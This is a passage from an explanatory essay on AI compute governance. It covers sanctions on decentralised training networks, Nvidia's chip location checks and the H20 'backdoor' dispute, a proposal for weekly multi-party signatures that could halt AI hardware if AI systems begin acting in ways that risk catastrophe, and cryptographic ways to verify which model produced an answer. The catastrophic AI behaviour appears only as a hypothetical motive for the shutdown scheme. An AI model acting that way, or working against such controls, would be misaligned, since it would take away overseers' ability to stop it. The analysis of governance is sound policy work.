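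Decentralised training, like Tornado Cash, depends on many participants. A project like Covenant-72B needs contributors with expensive servers, exchanges where they can sell their tokens, and buyers for those tokens. A sanctions listing might well deter enough of these participants to end a training run, even if nobody could delete the software.

The *Van Loon* ruling would give such projects limited protection. Chips have owners, so the court's reasoning doesn't protect people who supply hardware. It may not protect the contracts behind a compute market either, if token holders can vote to change them. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to an open-weight model. The developer may hold rights in the model but can't stop people from running copies they already have, and no court seems to have decided whether such a model is property under sanctions law.

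As with builders on Ethereum, one willing chip owner is enough to host an AI system that all the others refuse. But unlike a blockchain payment, which needs a willing builder only once, an AI service needs a willing host for as long as it runs, so authorities can have it removed repeatedly. If they took three days to trace and remove a system each time, and its operator took five minutes to rent another machine, the system would be offline about 0.1% of the time. However, if each owner refused to take it back, a market with 61 owners, as Akash had in June 2026, would run out of hosts after about six months.

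## Who should hold the controls, and can open networks help share them?

Whoever can see, ration or switch off AI chips gains power over everyone who depends on them. This is the most serious objection to compute governance, because more effective controls are also more dangerous. Records that expose a smuggler's shell company would also let a government see which chips its critics rent, and an authority that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a competitor's model.

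Many people depend on these chips without knowing it. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the machines that contain its processors. Controls limited to data-centre chips would not affect the processor inside a scanner, but they would affect a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service for analysis.

### Surveillance and favouritism

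Location checks would produce a list of where the world's AI chips are. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist writing for Tech Policy Press, warns that a tracking system could be hacked and could reveal sensitive sites. The danger depends on how precise the list is. A ping that places a chip within 450 km of Singapore is enough to rule out Shenzhen but is of little use to a saboteur. A registry of street addresses would be much more dangerous, though it would mostly expose small sites, because anyone can already find the largest data centres on satellite images.

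Hoefer also complains that honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers carried on. Small companies would feel this most, and some of the pressure already comes from Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This rule would hardly affect a global cloud company, but a provider that earned 60% of its revenue in China and couldn't find new customers elsewhere would have to give up more than a fifth of its total sales.

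Providers must also join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. These conditions may well catch smugglers, but they also show that a dominant supplier can decide who gets chips on terms no legislature has voted on.

### The dispute over backdoors

Governments have reasons to fear hardware that others control. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported the regulator's claim that tracking and remote shutdown technology in the H20 amounted to a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get into a device. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that the technology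 was mature.

Neither point is evidence of a backdoor in the H20. If anything, a proposal to add tracking suggests that officials did not already have it. China may also have had other motives for the summons. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that it came about two weeks after the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and China had an interest in steering buyers towards domestic chips. Still, any country that runs its economy on a rival's hardware has reason to worry about remote shutdown, and American politicians had given China more reason.

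Nvidia denied the claim. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published its statement against kill switches. Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain the keys to read what the chip encrypted. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's ability to get the keys undermined users' trust.

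This is a strong argument against giving one government a single key. It is weaker against a publicly documented licence that needs several parties' approval, because buyers would know about it in advance and one stolen key would not be enough. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject the whole idea, since it wanted to keep selling to China.

The 2025 statement did accept monitoring software, provided it ran with customers' "knowledge and consent". Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was largely optional until the company made it mandatory for foreign neoclouds, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The tool is not a kill switch, but consent means less if customers who refuse might lose access to new chips.

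Open designs could reduce the distrust. Ansari reports that the researchers behind FlexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor, recommend building it on open-source security designs such as OpenTitan. Chinese engineers could then look for backdoors in the design, but they would still have to check that the chips they received matched the design.

### Does decentralised AI spread power or danger?

Another response is to prevent anyone from gaining much control. Kryś and colleagues explain how decentralised AI could counterbalance the largest companies. Cheap, community-owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few providers. Contributors could also train models on private data, such as conversations or records from cars, without giving the data to a central company. Because the data need not cross borders, countries could work together on a model while keeping control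 of their own information.

One objection to open networks is that they also give the model to someone who wants to build a weapon, and nobody can take it back. Kryś and colleagues point out that running even an open-weight model at scale usually takes specialised data-centre chips, which gives governments a place to intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might remove that opportunity.

Some supporters of decentralisation accept much of this reply. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that decentralisation alone fails wherever attack is easier than defence, because people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in power permanently. He therefore wants developers to prioritise defensive technologies, such as better computer security and faster detection of pandemics. He also distrusts central control, because the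 people at the centre can cause the harm themselves.

Kryś and colleagues take no side, but suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do by other means. By that test, open training networks add little danger for now, since Covenant-72B was about as good as a model that anyone could download in 2023. For the same reason, these networks are not yet much of a counterweight to the leading companies. If they caught up, they would be a stronger counterweight but also more dangerous.

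### Three signatures a week

Splitting control keeps the off-switch but denies it to any single government or company. Buterin proposes doing this with a small security chip in all new industrial-scale AI hardware, leaving consumer devices alone. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each week, three major international bodies sign a message that allows AI hardware to keep running. At least one of them has no military ties.
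2. Owners download the signatures and pass them to their machines.
3. The security chip checks all three signatures and permits another week of computing.
4. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if AI systems start acting in ways that risk catastrophe. Buterin would rather begin with liability, which means making people pay for harm their AI causes, and treats the signatures as a fallback if something stronger is needed.

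Every machine would receive the same message, so the three bodies could not approve one company's chips and refuse another's. They could still sign in secret and give the message only to a friendly army. To prevent this, the security chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy and use them. This matters to Buterin because militaries seem the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt them from safety laws.

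Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a deadlock would prevent an inspection. Under Buterin's scheme, a deadlock would stop the chips.

### Refusal, capture and silence

If one body refused to sign, every covered chip in the world would stop within a week, including those serving hospitals and banks. This is how the pause is meant to work, but it also lets any signer threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession.

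A government that captured one of the three signing bodies could not keep its own chips running during a pause, because it would still need the other two signatures. It could stop everyone's chips by withholding the captured body's signature, but its own would stop too. That would deter most governments, though not one with plenty of chips outside the scheme.

If a cyberattack, a fire or a legal dispute delayed a signature, the effect would be the same as a refusal to sign. Losing a signing key might be worse. In Petrie's licence design, as Ansari describes it, the keys for checking signatures are stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. If Buterin's security chips worked the same way and a body lost its signing key, existing hardware could stop permanently. Spare keys would solve this, but thieves would have more keys to steal.

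Requiring fewer signatures would make accidental shutdowns rarer. If the chips need signatures from k of n bodies, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop them. The table assumes that each body independently fails to sign one week in 1,000.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Bodies that can keep them running | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 14% |
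| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |

A four-out-of-five threshold looks like the best compromise. No single body could cause a shutdown, but two could impose a pause, and anyone trying to prevent a pause would have to control four. The true risk of an accident would be higher than the table shows, because one cyberattack might hit several bodies at once.

The proposal also needs a way to stop owners from saving up permissions. Petrie's licences prevent this with a random number from each chip, but Buterin's messages can't include one because they are the same for every machine. The hardware could accept each week's message only once, but a new machine that had spent a year in a warehouse would have 52 unused messages, enough for its owner to run it for a year during a pause. Preventing this would require a clock that the owner could not reset or stop.

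### Hardware outside the scheme

Chips without the feature would keep running. At the growth in chip sales assumed earlier, older chips would still hold 10% of the world's AI computing power two and a half years after every new chip began to include the feature, and 1% after five years. Reaching Buterin's target would therefore take two and a half to five years, on top of the time to develop the scheme.

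By then, the protection would have weakened somewhat. Buterin expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and he calls the scheme a stopgap. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^22 in five years, which a single H100 could do in about a year.

Any country whose chipmakers left out the security chip would gain an advantage during a pause. The scheme therefore depends on both the United States and China taking part, and in 2025 China objected to the very possibility of remote shutdown. A scheme that treats both countries equally might be easier to accept than a switch controlled by the United States, but it seems unlikely that either country would let its military depend on three signatures from abroad.

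### What ledgers and proofs can show

Public ledgers could do a more modest job, which is to keep records that nobody can secretly change. A chip registry could use one without publishing everybody's inventory:

1. The registry calculates a 32-byte fingerprint of each chip's record, with a random number added so that outsiders cannot guess the contents.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a fingerprint of each pair.
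3. It repeats this until only one fingerprint is left, which takes 20 rounds for about a million chips.
4. It publishes that last fingerprint on a blockchain.

To prove that a chip is in the registry, its owner shows the record and 20 other fingerprints, 640 bytes in total. An inspector combines them and checks that the result matches the published fingerprint. Changing any record would change that fingerprint, so the registry could not alter its history unnoticed.

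| Tool | What it can show | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints on a ledger | Nobody changed a record after publication | 32 bytes per update, 640 bytes per check | Common on blockchains; a proposal for chip registries |
| Attestation | A chip with a certain key ran certain software | Small; Nvidia's tool is free to customers | Available on recent Nvidia chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a record | A fact about the record, without its contents | Small for simple facts | In use for some payments and government ID |
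| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | A certain model produced the answer | Much more than producing the answer | Practical only for small models |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The developer trained the model as declared | Too high for frontier models | Among the least mature tools Ansari reviews |

Attestation is the practical way to show which model ran. A secure enclave computes the model's fingerprint, runs the model, and signs a statement linking the fingerprint to the answer. This adds little computation, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and trust that the chip's owner has not extracted the signing key.

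A mathematical proof needs no such trust, and checking one can take far less work than the original calculation. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each grid has n rows and n columns. An inspector can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and check whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

Multiplying the full grids takes about 2n³ operations, but this check takes about 6n². For n = 4,096, that is about 1,365 times fewer operations. A wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, and passes 20 checks in a row at most about once in a million.

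For this simple check, the inspector needs the grids, which include the model's secret parameters. A zero-knowledge proof can hide them, but the company's computers must do extra cryptographic work for each step of the calculation. An H100 takes a quarter of a second to produce a 500-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model. If proving the answer takes 1,000 times as much computing as producing it, the proof would take about four minutes and cost about 14 cents at $2 a chip-hour. At the same ratio, proving a training run of 10^26 operations within 100 days would take 29 million H100s.

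Random sampling would make such proofs of answers affordable. The company could publish fingerprints of all its answers, and the inspector could then randomly choose one in 1,000 for it to prove. This would double the company's computing bill. If the company had secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 100 proofs would have a 63% chance of exposing it.

Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer, not that the model is safe or that the company isn't running another one elsewhere.

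### Facts from outside the ledger

The computers that maintain a blockchain can check signatures and arithmetic, but not whether a server is really in Malaysia. Somebody has to report its location, and a false report is as easy to record as a true one. If a smuggler put a copied serial number on another machine, the false entry would stay on the blockchain permanently.

Networks can require people who report facts to put down a deposit, which they lose if they lie. This helps only if somebody else can discover the truth. Having several people report the same fact also helps, unless they collude or all rely on the same faked signal.

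Besides using software, Nvidia will send people to check hardware in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A ledger could make those visits more useful by permanently recording what each company had declared beforehand. If a company's imports and inventory did not match, as with Megaspeed, nobody could later adjust the figures to hide the gap.

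### Rules built into a network

Hu and Rong want open networks to do more than keep records. Because legal orders may have no effect on these networks, they propose building rules into protocols, the technical instructions that a network's computers follow. They compare this to a barrier between traffic lanes, which works whether or not drivers know the law.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished *regulative* rules from *constitutive* ones. A regulative rule governs something people can already do, as a speed limit governs driving. A constitutive rule defines what counts as doing an activity at all, as the rules of chess define a legal move. A network could apply a constitutive rule by accepting orders for computing only from agents with a verified identifier. The software would reject any other order, so there would be no violation to punish.

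Two draft standards for Ethereum show how open networks might help share the controls. ERC-8004 would give AI agents public records of their identity, their reputation and checks on their work. ERC-8183 would hold a customer's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job. Customers could also add a rule that blocks payment to agents with a poor reputation. Neither standard is mature or widely used.

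These standards would help honest customers avoid bad agents, but they would do much less against someone who wants an agent to cause harm and could pay it in ordinary tokens outside the system. An agent with a ruined reputation could register again under a new name unless registration was expensive, which would shut out poorer users. The network also has no way to check the work itself, so it relies on evaluators, who can lie or make mistakes.

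Hu and Rong accept that agents may move to networks with looser rules. They think the problem is manageable because relatively few people build the underlying systems, and governments can still talk to them. This is probably true of the makers of secure enclaves, which are large companies. It is less convincing for blockchains, since anyone can copy the open-source software and start a new network. The standards also control only payments and reputation, so an agent that has already paid for a machine could keep running.

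### Who would write the rules?

If protocols did govern AI, the people who wrote them would have great power. Hu and Rong warn that these people, including enclave makers, blockchain developers and certification bodies, are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. They set four conditions for such rules, and the weekly signatures and Nvidia's mandatory location checks both fall short of them, in different ways.

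| Condition | What it requires | Weekly signatures | Nvidia's location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justified right to make the rules | Depends on who chooses the signers | The company set the requirement itself |
| Contestability | A real way to challenge and change the rules | Hard if the keys are fixed in the hardware | Customers can complain or buy other chips |
| Transparency | People can understand what the rules do and why | Good if the signatures are public | Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that refuse |
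| Non-domination | Nobody has arbitrary power over others | No favourites, but each signer can stop everything | One supplier decides |

Contestability conflicts with a main attraction of blockchains, which is that no single party can change the rules. Hu and Rong suggest formal upgrade procedures, rules that expire unless renewed, and the option to split off a new version of the network. Each lets people correct bad rules, but a powerful group could also use it to remove good ones.

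Token holders could vote on the rules, as Akash's token holders did on whether to move to another blockchain. But Hu and Rong note that turnout in such votes is low, wealthy holders have more votes, and people without tokens have none. Someone harmed by an AI agent on Akash probably owns no Akash tokens. Leaving the rules to a small group of insiders is no better, as the Bittensor dispute showed. Developers may also have aims that conflict with a government's. Ethereum's developers are already planning a rule that would make sanctions harder to enforce.

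Elected legislatures have a much better claim to set rules for their own countries. Their claim is weaker abroad. People in Malaysia, for example, cannot vote for the US Congress, even though its laws affect their data centres. A control that can stop other countries' computers should therefore come from a treaty, with a court or panel where those countries can challenge its use. Engineers would still write the software, but they would not decide whose computers it could shut down.

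Hu and Rong similarly call for protocol rules to operate within institutions that make those rules legitimate and open to challenge. They acknowledge that no existing proposal meets all four conditions. Until one does, open networks are better suited to checking how authorities use their controls than to holding the controls themselves. For example, a public record of every shutdown order would let outsiders see whom an authority had targeted and how often, even if they could not stop the orders.
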